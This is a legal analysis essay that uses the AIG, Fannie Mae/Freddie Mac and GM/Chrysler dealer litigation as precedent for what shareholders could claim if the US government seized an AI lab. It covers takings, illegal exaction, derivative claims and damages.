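# The AIG and Fannie Mae shareholder suits as precedent for a government seizure of an AI lab

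## What shareholders can claim when the government takes over a company

In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the United States government took control of three of the country's largest financial companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG), and the government received 79.9 percent of AIG's equity as part of the deal. The same month, a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship, meaning it ran them in place of their boards and shareholders. Shareholders of all three companies sued, arguing that the government had taken value that belonged to them. Some of that litigation was still under way in July 2026, when an appeals court upheld an $812 million judgment for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac investors.

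AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable AI models. If the US government took control of one, could its shareholders recover anything, and from whom? The suits over the 2008 rescues of AIG and Fannie Mae are among the closest modern precedents, and they are mostly discouraging for shareholders. The shareholders struggled largely because they first had to show that the claims belonged to them.

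### Why the question has come up in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares instead of cash. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, attacked the idea as nationalization. Lichtenberg cites an estimate from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including Intel.

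The two plans differ most in whether companies would have a choice. The Sanders tax would be compulsory. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports that under the framework Trump and OpenAI have discussed, companies would donate a small stake, which some in the industry put at between 1 and 5 percent. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent, though the talks were still very preliminary.

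Consent can be hard to judge from the outside, though. AIG's directors voted for the government's terms too. Chief Judge Prost (2017) recounted in *Starr International Company v. United States*, the appeal that decided the AIG case, that all but one director thought the loan was better than bankruptcy.

In November the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalizing the labs and giving their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he proposed that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposed both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, which covers equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships.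 He argued that either kind would replace competition with political decisions about which firms and technologies deserve support.

The Pentagon has already used national security powers against an AI lab. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the department had responded by threatening to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove those limits. On March 4, the company received a letter confirming the designation. Amodei (2026) then announced a court challenge in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

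In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled the designation unlawful, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But an appeals panel in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

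That dispute concerns Anthropic's access to government business, and no shareholder has lost shares because of it. It matters here because a government that seized a lab would probably justify the seizure with the same kind of reason, and judges have so far split on how much weight that reason deserves.

### Takings and illegal exactions

Shareholders seeking money from the government after a takeover have two main constitutional theories, which rest on opposite accounts of what the government did.

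A taking is a government acquisition of private property for public use. The power to seize property without the owner's consent is older than the Constitution, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) explains, and the Fifth Amendment leaves that power in place but requires just compensation. The Supreme Court has defined just compensation as "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken" (quoted in Justia's *Just Compensation*). Courts measure it by what the owner lost, not by what the government gained.

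The government generally owes compensation for seizing property even when it has a good reason. The Supreme Court has said that the Takings Clause is meant to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should carry. National defense is one such burden. A national security motive would therefore not by itself defeat a takings claim by a lab's owners, and it might even help them show that the government had put their property to public use.

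An illegal exaction is money or property that the government obtained without legal authority and may have to return. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, made this claim in the AIG suit. Starr was controlled by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg. The Federal Reserve had made its loan to AIG under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency loans to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere. Starr argued that Section 13(3) lets the Federal Reserve charge interest on such a loan but does not let the government take a share of the borrower's equity.

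Starr also pleaded, in the alternative, that the same acquisition was a taking. Plaintiffs commonly do this, because a takings claim traditionally assumes that the government had authority to act and owes the price, while an exaction claim denies the authority. Suppose the government used the Defense Production Act to acquire a lab's shares. The owners would first argue that a statute about directing production does not reach share ownership. If the court read the statute more broadly than that, the exaction claim would fail, and the owners would need the takings claim to fall back on. (Whether an act that no law authorized can also be a taking is a disputed point of its own.)

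### Which court hears which claim

Nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has consented. For most large claims, Congress consented in the Tucker Act. A judge of the United States Court of Federal Claims, or Claims Court, tries these cases without a jury. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, reviews the Claims Court's decisions, and the Supreme Court may review the Federal Circuit's.

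Takings plaintiffs can establish jurisdiction in the Claims Court more easily than exaction plaintiffs. The case digest in Midpage's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017) lists two Federal Circuit precedents for this. Under *Jan's Helicopter Service* (2008), the Takings Clause itself obliges the government to pay, which is enough for jurisdiction. Under *Norman* (2005), someone alleging an exaction has to identify a statute or other provision that requires the government to pay money back.

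The Claims Court mostly awards money. Owners who wanted a court order returning their company or stopping the takeover would go to a federal district court. Anthropic has sought this kind of order against its designation. An appeal from a district court in Washington would go to the D.C. Circuit, not the Federal Circuit.

District courts can also hear contract claims against defendants other than the United States. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders used both routes to challenge the net worth sweep, a 2012 change that sent nearly all of the two companies' net worth to the Treasury every quarter. In the Claims Court they sued the United States. The Federal Circuit allowed this in 2022, reasoning that the FHFA's adoption of the sweep was an exercise of executive power and so "attributable to the United States", as Fed Circuit Blog (2022) reported. In the district court they sued the FHFA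 as conservator, along with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for breaking the terms on which investors held their shares, and only this contract route led to a judgment for shareholders.

### Direct and derivative claims

A direct claim belongs to the shareholder, who keeps any recovery. A derivative claim belongs to the company, and a shareholder may bring it on the company's behalf only under strict conditions. In a takeover, it can be hard to tell which kind a claim is.

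If a company with 100 shares worth $10 each issues 398 new shares to the government, the government will hold 398 of the 498 shares, or 79.9 percent. The existing shareholders keep all their shares, but each share now represents 1/498 of the company instead of 1/100. This reduction in the fraction of the company that each existing share represents is called dilution.

The old owners' loss from dilution depends on what the government paid. If it paid the full $10 a share, the company received $3,980 and is now worth $4,980, so every share is still worth $10. The old owners have lost their voting majority but no money. If the government paid nothing, the company is still worth $1,000 and each share is worth about $2.01. The old owners have together lost about $799, which is also the value of the government's new shares.

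A shareholder from before the takeover would say that the government took four fifths of the owners' stake for itself. The company would say that it handed over shares worth $3,980 and got nothing back. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first makes the shareholders the plaintiffs, while the second makes the company the plaintiff.

Under Delaware law, which governs AIG's corporate affairs and would govern those of OpenAI and Anthropic, courts classify such claims using a test from a 2004 case, *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette*. They ask whether the company or its shareholders individually suffered the alleged harm, and which of them would receive the benefit of any recovery. When a company issues shares too cheaply, Delaware courts usually treat the loss as the company's and the fall in each share's value as a result of that loss, so any recovery would also go to the company.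 If a court ordered the government to pay the company $3,980, the company would be worth $4,980 and every share would be back at $10. An investor who had already sold at $2.01 would get nothing, and the gain would go to the buyer of those shares.

Starr tried to get around the problem by comparing AIG's new shares to "a physical seizure of four out of every five shares". If the government had taken 80 of the 100 old shares in the example, each owner would have lost specific shares to it, and the claim would look much more like the owner's own. Prost, writing for the Federal Circuit, rejected the comparison, holding that there is "a material difference" between issuing new equity and transferring existing stock. The government can end up with about four fifths of a company either way, so the method of a takeover could decide whether a lab's investors have a claim of their own.

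Under the federal rule, shareholders with only a derivative claim generally cannot enforce the company's rights unless management has refused to sue for reasons other than good-faith business judgment. Starr asked AIG's board to sue the government, the board declined, and in 2013 the Claims Court dismissed the derivative claims. This condition may be even harder to meet if the government has just installed the people who would decide whether to sue it.

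### The main suits and how they ended

- 2011: Starr sued the United States in the Claims Court over the AIG takeover, eventually seeking more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders.
- 2015: After a 37-day trial, the Claims Court held that the government's acquisition of AIG equity was an illegal exaction. It awarded no damages. The Federal Circuit later vacated this ruling, so the opinion survives only as one trial judge's reasoning and binds no court.
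- May 2017: The Federal Circuit vacated the exaction judgment and ordered the Claims Court to dismiss the shareholders' direct claims over the equity, because those claims belonged to AIG. It did not decide whether the acquisition was legal.
- March 2018: The Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's case, as SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records.
- 2017: In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of most claims against the net worth sweep but sent some contract claims back to the district court.
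- 2021: In *Collins v. Yellen*, the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had not exceeded its statutory authority as conservator by adopting the sweep.
- 2022: The Federal Circuit ruled that the shareholders' direct constitutional claims over the sweep were really derivative.
- August 2025: The Federal Circuit affirmed the dismissal of another takings suit over the sweep, by two stockholders, according to Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025).
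- July 2026: The D.C. Circuit affirmed the $812 million judgment for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders, which, as Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) sets out, rested on contract law and not on the Constitution.

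## The AIG trial: why taking 79.9 percent of the company was unlawful

The Federal Circuit later vacated the 2015 ruling for Starr, but the trial judge's reasoning still matters here. He had to decide whether a law that lets officials lend to a company or direct its work also lets them take its shares, and that question could come up again with an AI lab.

The trial judge, Thomas Wheeler (2015), gives the fullest account of the rescue in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*. On appeal, Prost treated the main events as undisputed but did not endorse Wheeler's other findings.

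### The rescue of September 2008

AIG's insurance businesses were profitable in 2008, but the company was running out of cash. One subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against losses on debt, and much of that debt depended on subprime mortgages. When the debt lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell, AIG had to give the swap buyers cash as collateral. AIG had also lent out securities for cash and invested the cash in mortgage assets with an average maturity of about five years, although the borrowers of the securities could demand their cash back within days.

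On Friday, September 12, AIG told the New York Fed that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By Sunday the estimate was $45 billion, and by Monday it was more than $75 billion. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early that Monday, which made private lenders even more cautious. JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs tried to put together a group of banks to rescue AIG but failed, mainly because bankers thought AIG needed to borrow tens of billions more than it was worth.

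On Tuesday the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors invoked Section 13(3) and approved a loan of up to $85 billion. AIG would have to pay 12 percent interest plus fees and hand over a 79.9 percent stake. Morgan Stanley was borrowing from the Federal Reserve at 3 percent or less that month and gave up no equity. Officials kept the AIG stake below 80 percent because, above that level, accounting rules would probably have forced the New York Fed to put AIG's assets and debts on its own books.

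Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, telephoned AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, that afternoon. He gave the board about two hours to accept and told Willumstad that he would lose his job. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, later described the offer as "take it or leave it". Eleven of the twelve directors voted for the loan. Willumstad then signed a signature page with nothing attached, and AIG faxed it to the New York Fed at 8:44 p.m. The government sent the final terms seven minutes later, still without specifying what form the equity would take.

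That gap cost shareholders money. The Board of Governors had approved warrants, which are options to buy shares at a set price. They carry no votes until the holder exercises them, and exercising these would have cost the government about $30 billion. Over the next few days, the government's lawyers replaced the warrants with preferred stock, which would carry 79.9 percent of the votes as soon as AIG issued it and could later be converted into common shares. The Board of Governors never voted on the new terms. AIG received them on the evening of September 21, shortly before its directors met and approved the deal. Apart from its commitment to lend, the government paid for the stock by forgiving $500,000 of AIG's debt.

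AIG's common shareholders did not vote on the deal either, and Wheeler found that the government had planned it that way. Davis Polk & Wardwell was the New York Fed's outside law firm. One of its emails, dated September 17, read: "avoiding a SH vote we don't control is a primary goal". ("SH" stood for shareholder.)

Officials doubted that either the Federal Reserve or the Treasury could legally own the shares, so they created a trust to hold them for the "sole benefit of the Treasury". The New York Fed chose the three trustees, all of whom had held positions in the Federal Reserve System. The trust agreement dates from January 2009, and the trust received the stock that March.

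By then the government had been in charge of AIG for months. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had found a new chief executive, Edward Liddy, in less than a day. Hundreds of officials and outside advisers oversaw the company, and AIG had to pay for the advisers. Paulson testified that the government had in effect nationalized AIG.

AIG repaid the $85 billion loan plus about $6.7 billion in interest and fees, but the government kept its stake. It converted the preferred stock into common shares in 2011 and had sold them all by the end of 2012, for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

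### The lawsuit and the emails

Starr sued in November 2011 for itself and two classes of shareholders. The first class held AIG stock from September 16 to 22, 2008, while the government was acquiring its stake. The second held stock on June 30, 2009, when AIG's shareholders approved a reverse stock split. Shareholders had to opt in, and 274,991 did. The trial lasted 37 days in the fall of 2014. Its 36 witnesses included Paulson, Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis.

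Starr got some of its best evidence because of how the government defended itself. Communications between lawyers and their clients are normally confidential, but Wheeler ordered the government to produce its lawyers' communications about whether the equity term was legal, because it was arguing that the term was legal. When the government then called two Davis Polk partners to testify about advice they had given, Wheeler ruled that this waived confidentiality for the firm's work on AIG as well. Starr could therefore use emails in which the government's lawyers worried about whether the deal was legal.

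### Why the judge found an illegal exaction

Wheeler thought the government had treated AIG much more harshly than other troubled firms, for no legitimate purpose. The government's experts disagreed. One testified that the risk of lending to AIG was extremely high, and another that the loan would not have paid enough for that risk without the equity. But Wheeler said shareholders could win only if the government had broken the law, and unfair treatment alone was not enough.

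Wheeler began with the conditions that Section 13(3) sets for Federal Reserve loans. At least five governors must approve a loan, in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and the loan must be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank making it. The only charge the section mentions is interest, at rates that Reserve Banks set under another part of the act. He concluded that Congress had authorized the Federal Reserve to charge only interest.

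The Federal Reserve had never demanded equity from a borrower before AIG, which supported the argument that taking the 79.9 percent stake was unlawful. From 1932 to 1936 it made 123 loans under Section 13(3), including $300,000 to a typewriter company and $250,000 to a vegetable grower.

Borrowers could pledge stock as collateral, as one did in 1933 with 5,000 shares of a brewing company, along with certificates for barrels of brandy and rum. But a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays. The government kept AIG's stock after repayment and sold it at a profit, so Wheeler treated the stock as part of the loan's price.

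The government also relied on Section 4 of the Federal Reserve Act, which gives Reserve Banks the incidental powers "necessary to carry on the business of banking". Wheeler rejected this argument, citing the Supreme Court's 1924 decision in *Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond v. Malloy*. Under that decision, authority to do one thing includes the power to do whatever is needed to accomplish it, but not "to do another and separate thing". Wheeler considered owning a company and running its business to be separate from lending to it.

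Section 13(3) also makes loans subject to "such limitations, restrictions, and regulations" as the Board of Governors may prescribe, and the government argued that this covered the equity term. Wheeler relied on a line of cases about officials who had demanded unauthorized payments for permissions they were free to refuse. In *Suwannee Steamship* (1960), an official would let a company sell two ships abroad only if it paid the government $20,000. The court held that the power to refuse the sale did not include the power to charge for approving it. The comparison is imperfect, because a stake in a borrower can compensate a lender for risk, while the $20,000 had nothing to do with whether the ships should be sold.

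He also found support in the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which he read as barring government bodies from acquiring a controlling stake that makes a company an agency of the government unless Congress expressly authorizes it. He gave this point only one sentence, but it may be the part of his reasoning that applies most easily to an AI lab, because it does not depend on the wording of a banking statute.

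A Davis Polk lawyer wrote in a September 17 email that the government "is on thin ice and they know it". In October, Baxter agreed with the Federal Reserve's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, that "there is no power" for the Federal Reserve to hold AIG shares. Wheeler thought such emails confirmed his reading. He also dismissed the trust as form over substance, because the New York Fed picked the trustees and the Treasury got the benefits.

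The emails show that officials knew they were taking a legal risk, but they are weaker evidence of what the statute means. Some of them concern whether the Federal Reserve could own the stock, not whether it could require AIG to issue stock for the Treasury's benefit. Alvarez had written in September that it would be "fine if Treasury takes the stock". In a separate opinion on appeal, Judge Wallach wrote that Wheeler had clearly erred in attributing some draft memos to Alvarez. Subordinates had written them, and Alvarez had crossed out whole sections.

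### Consent under pressure

The government argued that none of this mattered because AIG's board had agreed to the terms. An AI lab's owners could easily face the same argument if the lab's directors issued shares to the government because they feared losing contracts or being forced to change their models.

Wheeler thought AIG had been "at the Government's mercy", but he found that courts disagreed about whether the threat of bankruptcy makes consent involuntary. In 1884 the Supreme Court sided with a company that had to either submit to an illegal charge or close its business. A federal judge ruled the other way in Starr's parallel suit against the New York Fed, writing that "a choice between a rock and a hard place is still a choice".

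He did not have to settle the disagreement, because he held that even voluntary consent is no defense to an illegal exaction. "A person or entity cannot ratify an illegal government action," he wrote. Officials get their powers from Congress, and on this view a company's consent cannot expand them. He cited cases in which courts had found illegal exactions even though an airline had paid its first fees without protest, or a pipeline company had agreed to a fee to get a right-of-way.

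The government's best precedent was *United States v. Edmonston* (1901). A buyer had paid $2.50 an acre for public land when the legal price was $1.25, and the Supreme Court refused him a refund because he had paid voluntarily. Wheeler limited that case to honest mistakes by both sides about how much the government may charge. He said officials had acted deliberately with AIG.

He also rejected the argument that Starr had waived its claim by waiting to sue until it had benefited from the rescue. Starr had sued within the six-year time limit. He reasoned that the government could hardly blame shareholders for failing to object when it had worked to keep them out of the process.

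Wheeler never decided whether consent defeats a takings claim, though he had listed that as one of the two main issues in the case. He followed precedents that treat takings and illegal exaction claims as alternatives, so his finding that the government had acted without authority also disposed of Starr's takings claim. Starr's lawyer had accepted that Starr needed only one of the two claims to win.

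Investors in a lab whose board gave in to pressure could use Wheeler's ruling on consent only if they first showed that no law authorized the government to acquire the shares. If a law did authorize it, they would have only a takings claim, and the government could still argue that the board's vote was consent.

### Did he read the Federal Reserve's powers too narrowly?

*Starr International Co. v. United States* (2016), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argued that Judge Wheeler read the Federal Reserve Act's grant of incidental powers too narrowly. If those powers cover only what the rest of the act expressly grants, it argued, the clause granting them has no purpose. It also criticized him for relying on three cases from before 1925 that had little to do with the act.

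A more recent line of cases favors the government. The National Bank Act gives national banks incidental powers in nearly the same words as the Federal Reserve Act. In *Arnold Tours v. Camp* (1972), a federal appeals court held that an activity can be "necessary" to banking if it is "convenient or useful in connection with" an express power. Several other appeals courts have adopted that reading. The Harvard comment argued that the equity term was easy to defend by this standard, since the New York Fed could reasonably have believed that it needed voting control of a badly managed borrower to make sure it was repaid.

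The comment also cited an 1876 Supreme Court decision that let a national bank accept stock while renegotiating a troubled asset, even though the law barred such banks from dealing in stocks. The decision helps the government somewhat, but taking stock to salvage an old loan is different from demanding 79.9 percent of a company as a condition of making a new one.

Judge Wallach reached the same conclusion as the comment for slightly different reasons. Section 13(3) requires a loan to be "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank. He read this as letting the Reserve Bank choose the form of security, and he considered equity a common form. He also cited a regulation that lets national banks accept a borrower's stock warrants in addition to interest.

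Neither point fully answers Wheeler. Wallach called the equity collateral, but the government did not return it when AIG repaid. The regulation he cited allows a bank to take warrants only if it does not exercise them, but the government took voting stock and later converted it into common shares.

A footnote by Prost may offer the government a better argument. She noted that the 2008 law creating the financial bailout fund required the Federal Reserve to tell Congress about any warrants or other potential equity it received for Section 13(3) loans. Congress apparently thought the loans could include such terms, though a reporting requirement does not by itself authorize them.

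Wallach's second objection could have ended the exaction claim before trial. Exaction claims generally need a law that requires repayment, and Section 13(3) does not mention repayment. Wheeler found that the section requires it "by necessary implication", because otherwise the government could nationalize a company "without fear of any claims or reprisals". Wallach replied that this was an argument about what the law should do, not what it does. If he is right, owners of a seized lab could prove that officials exceeded their powers and still have no exaction claim for money.

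The other two appeals judges addressed neither objection, so the legality of the equity term remains open, with one trial judge against it and one appeals judge for it.

### The reverse stock split

The second class of shareholders lost even at trial. The government could convert all its preferred stock into common shares only if AIG had enough common shares available to issue. AIG's charter allowed 5 billion, and investors already held about 3 billion.

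At the annual meeting on June 30, 2009, AIG asked shareholders to approve two changes. The first, raising the share limit from 5 billion to 9.225 billion, needed the approval of the common shareholders voting separately from the government, and it failed. The second, a reverse stock split that merged every 20 issued shares into one, passed. It reduced the issued shares to about 150 million but left the limit at 5 billion, so about 4.85 billion shares were available to issue, more than enough for the government's conversion.

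Starr argued that the government had arranged the split to avoid needing the common shareholders' approval. There were some grounds for suspicion, because other shareholders had sued in Delaware in November 2008 for a separate vote on any increase in authorized shares, and AIG had told the court that they would get one. The split made the shares available without that vote.

But Wheeler found little evidence of a plan. AIG's stock had sometimes closed below $1, and the New York Stock Exchange was threatening to remove it. AIG's finance chief testified that the reverse split was his idea for keeping the listing. About 85 percent of the votes cast by common shareholders, including Starr's, were in favor. Exchanging the government's preferred stock for common shares came up only in 2010.

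Prost upheld this part of the judgment, noting that the government had waited well over a year after the split to convert. The shareholders lost this claim on the evidence. The government did not dispute that they could bring it themselves, because by June 2009 the government was already AIG's controlling shareholder.

The first class won but was awarded zero dollars, because Wheeler found that its stock would have been worthless without the loan. Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* (2015) called the ruling the first time a court had decisively rebuked the government for one of its responses to the financial crisis, but predicted that the officials involved would shrug it off. Both sides appealed. According to Carrier Management (2015), observers had expected the government to appeal, even though it owed nothing, to protect itself against lawsuits over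 future rescues.

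## Why AIG's shareholders were awarded nothing

After ruling that the government had no authority to take AIG's stock, Judge Wheeler had to decide what it owed the people who had held AIG shares that September. Starr asked for about $35 billion. Wheeler awarded nothing, reasoning that the shares would have been worthless without the government's loan.

The Federal Circuit vacated the trial judge's judgment in 2017 without deciding whether he was right to award zero damages, so his reasoning about damages binds no other court. But he took his test from *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (Dyk, 2014), a Federal Circuit decision about car dealers that still binds the Claims Court. Shareholders in a later takeover would have to meet that test or explain why it should not apply to them.

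### What the government's stake was worth

One of Starr's experts, S.P. Kothari, started from AIG's closing price on September 24, 2008, which was $3.31. According to Wheeler, that was the first trading day on which the public knew all the material terms of the loan. It was also AIG's lowest price in the three days from September 22. Kothari then calculated as follows:

- 14.691 billion shares at $3.31 each come to about $48.6 billion.
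- The government's 79.9 percent of that is about $38.9 billion.
- Taking off another 8.9 percent, to exclude certain equity units, leaves $35.378 billion.

The count of 14.69 billion shares looks too high, since investors held only about 2.95 billion AIG shares at the time. It makes sense if Kothari also counted the common shares that the government's preferred stock could be converted into. Investors would then hold 20.1 percent of the total and the government 79.9 percent.

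Deloitte, the New York Fed's auditor, also valued the stake, at $24.5 billion, using a share price of $2.29. AIG and its valuation consultant, KPMG, both used $2.05 and valued it at $23 billion. All three used the share price for September 16, the day AIG's board accepted the first terms, which accounts for most of the difference from Kothari's figure.

Even the New York Fed's auditor thought the government had acquired stock worth more than $24 billion for $500,000. The remaining dispute was whether the shareholders had lost anything.

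### The owner's loss and the taker's gain

Wheeler refused to use the September 24 price because it already reflected the $85 billion loan. Damages based on that price would make the government pay for "a propped-up stock price that it helped create". He cited *United States v. Cors* (1949), in which the Supreme Court held that the government should not, in fairness, have to pay for "value which the government itself created".

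He also relied on the rule that the owner's loss determines compensation. Justice Holmes stated the test in *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910): "What has the owner lost? not, What has the taker gained?"

The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003). Washington State required lawyers to pool some of their clients' money in accounts whose interest paid for legal aid. The Court held that the clients who sued were owed nothing because they had lost nothing, since they would not have received any interest without the program.

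Under this rule, the government's profit on AIG's stock did not count. Wheeler wrote that common sense suggested returning the money to the shareholders, but he thought the precedents required him to look only at their loss.

To measure the loss, the judge needed the but-for value of the shares, meaning what they would have been worth without the challenged government action. He found that AIG would have filed for bankruptcy, most likely that same week. A bankrupt company pays its shareholders last, and a chart in evidence showed that shareholders had typically recovered nothing in large US bankruptcies. Regulators would also have seized AIG's insurance subsidiaries, the healthy part of the group, to protect policyholders.

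Marshall Huebner of Davis Polk compared a bankruptcy to a stack of champagne glasses, in which the wine fills the secured creditors' glasses at the top, spills down to other creditors, and runs out before it reaches the shareholders. John Studzinski, one of AIG's own advisers, had told its board on September 21 that 20 percent of something was better than "100 percent of nothing".

The finding that AIG would have gone bankrupt is hard to dispute, since private lenders had already refused to save it. The finding that its shares would have been worth nothing is somewhat weaker. Wheeler stated it flatly in some passages, but in another he wrote that shareholders would "most likely" have lost everything. A company that runs out of cash can also still own valuable businesses. However, Starr had the burden of proving a loss.

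### The car dealers' case

*A & D Auto Sales* arose from the rescues of General Motors (GM) and Chrysler. Car sales had fallen by more than 37 percent in a year, and by late 2008 both companies were asking Congress for help. The government lent GM $13.4 billion and Chrysler $4 billion to keep them running while they drew up plans to become viable.

The government rejected both companies' first plans and told them to cut their dealer networks faster, pointing out that they could do this quickly in bankruptcy. State and federal laws normally protect car dealers from losing their franchises, but a bankrupt company can reject contracts it no longer wants. Both companies filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and the government provided another $38 billion. Chrysler alone rejected 789 franchise agreements.

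Some of the dealers sued the United States, alleging that the government had taken their franchises by making the terminations a condition of the money. The Claims Court refused to dismiss the suits, and the government appealed. Since there had been no trial, the Federal Circuit had to assume that the dealers' account of the facts was true.

Dyk, writing for the court, accepted much of the dealers' theory. He concluded that their franchise agreements were property and that the government could be liable if it had coerced GM and Chrysler into terminating them, but not if it had merely persuaded the companies to do so.

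Earlier cases show how hard that line is to draw. In 1953 a court held the United States liable after it mistakenly sold military equipment to private buyers and then got the Philippines to block its export. American forces had just liberated the Philippines, which could hardly refuse. But in 2000 the Federal Circuit found no taking when California banned some cigarette vending machines to qualify for federal grants, because Congress had offered an incentive and California had chosen to accept it.

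Dyk left the question of coercion for trial and listed facts that would matter, including whether the companies could have survived without the money and whether they would have dropped the dealers anyway. Like AIG, GM and Chrysler had signed loan agreements that defined their rights against the government, and Dyk remarked that they might have no takings claim themselves for that reason.

The dealers brought a regulatory takings claim, which means they alleged that the government had destroyed the value of their property without acquiring it. Dyk held that anyone making such a claim must show what the property would have been worth "but for the government action". The dealers' complaints were inadequate because they did not explain how the franchises could have kept any value if the government had let GM and Chrysler fail. The court allowed the dealers to amend their complaints.

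The Chrysler dealers pursued their claims for seven more years. The Claims Court heard the case in the spring of 2019, with nine dealers representing the rest. The dealers' experts conceded that Chrysler would have gone bankrupt in 2009 in any case, but argued that a buyer would have kept the company and all its dealerships open.

The government's experts testified that no such buyer existed. Without federal money, they said, Chrysler would have closed its factories and gone straight into liquidation. A bankruptcy trustee would then have rejected every franchise agreement, because keeping them would have meant paying for warranty repairs and buying back unsold cars.

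The Claims Court agreed with the government's experts. It also found no coercion, because Chrysler had been shrinking its dealer network for years and had chosen which dealers to drop, and the government had been willing to give Chrysler $750 million to go through bankruptcy on its own. In December 2020 the Federal Circuit affirmed in an unpublished opinion that relied only on the lack of but-for value. The dealers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that its precedents did not allow such hypothetical analysis. The Court refused on December 13, 2021 (Fed Circuit Blog, *Mike Finnin Motors, Inc. v. United States*).

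Wheeler, who ruled while the dealers' case was still pending, called it "closely analogous" to AIG's. An important difference is that the government acquired valuable stock in AIG's case and sold it, whereas the dealers' franchises simply ended. Dyk noted that the government had neither appropriated the franchises nor passed them to anyone else. He stated his rule for regulatory takings, and Wheeler applied it to an illegal exaction without discussing whether it carried over.

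### No loan, or a lawful loan?

Wheeler first asked what the shares would have been worth "but for the challenged government actions", then rephrased this as what they would have been worth if the government "had done nothing". These are different questions, because Starr was challenging the 79.9 percent stake, not the loan. If only the stake is removed, AIG still gets its $85 billion and the shareholders keep the whole company.

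Starr International pressed this point in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), which asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The petition complained that Wheeler had ignored the possibility of a lawful loan with no equity attached.

Kothari's figures show roughly how much depends on this choice. If all of AIG's common stock was worth $48.6 billion after the rescue, the old shareholders' 20.1 percent was worth about $9.8 billion. The table compares that value with three alternatives.

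| What the government might have done instead | Value of the old shareholders' stake | Their loss from the actual deal |
|---|---|---|
| Made no loan | $0 | None (they gained $9.8 billion) |
| Made the same loan for interest and fees only | $48.6 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Made the same loan, taken the warrants its Board of Governors had approved, and paid $30 billion to exercise them | $15.8 billion | $6.0 billion |

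Which row applies depends on exactly what was illegal. Wheeler held that the Federal Reserve could not take equity at all, which points to the second row. A judge who thought it could take equity, but only on terms its Board of Governors had approved, might choose the third. The amounts are illustrative, since they assume nothing else about AIG would have changed.

However, the Federal Reserve might not have lent on those terms. Section 13(3) allowed it to lend to AIG but did not require it to, and one of the government's experts testified that interest and fees alone would not have compensated for the risk.

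Other evidence, however, makes a loan without equity seem more likely than no loan. Officials believed that an AIG bankruptcy could bring down much of the financial system, and they were lending to other troubled firms without asking for equity. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, also recalled in a 2010 interview that officials had considered dropping the equity term when they saw the legal problem. "Maybe strike that and not take equity," the interview record reads. "But then thought of taxpayer." This suggests that officials saw the stake as a good deal for the public rather than a precondition for lending, though the record is brief and the interview took place almost two years after the event. Wheeler did not weigh any of this evidence when he set damages.

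The government has a stronger reply in *A & D Auto Sales*. Like AIG's shareholders, the dealers challenged a condition of the rescue, that the car companies drop dealers, rather than the rescue itself. Dyk still asked what would have happened without a rescue. Wheeler was following the closest guidance he had from the court above him, and a future Claims Court judge might well feel bound to do the same.

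The government also argued that issuing new shares to itself had cost shareholders nothing, because AIG's share price rose after September 16. But the rise shows only that investors preferred the whole package to what they had expected before, not what the shares would have been worth if the package had left out the equity.

The appeals judges disagreed about whether Starr had been injured, and they did not settle the question. In *Starr International Company v. US* (Prost and Wallach, 2017), Judge Wallach was inclined to think Starr might have suffered no real injury, because its shares would have been worthless without the government's help. Chief Judge Prost replied in a footnote that both sides "fervently dispute" what the shares would have been worth without the dilution. She also noted "the oddity" of saying that dilution does not injure a stockholder.

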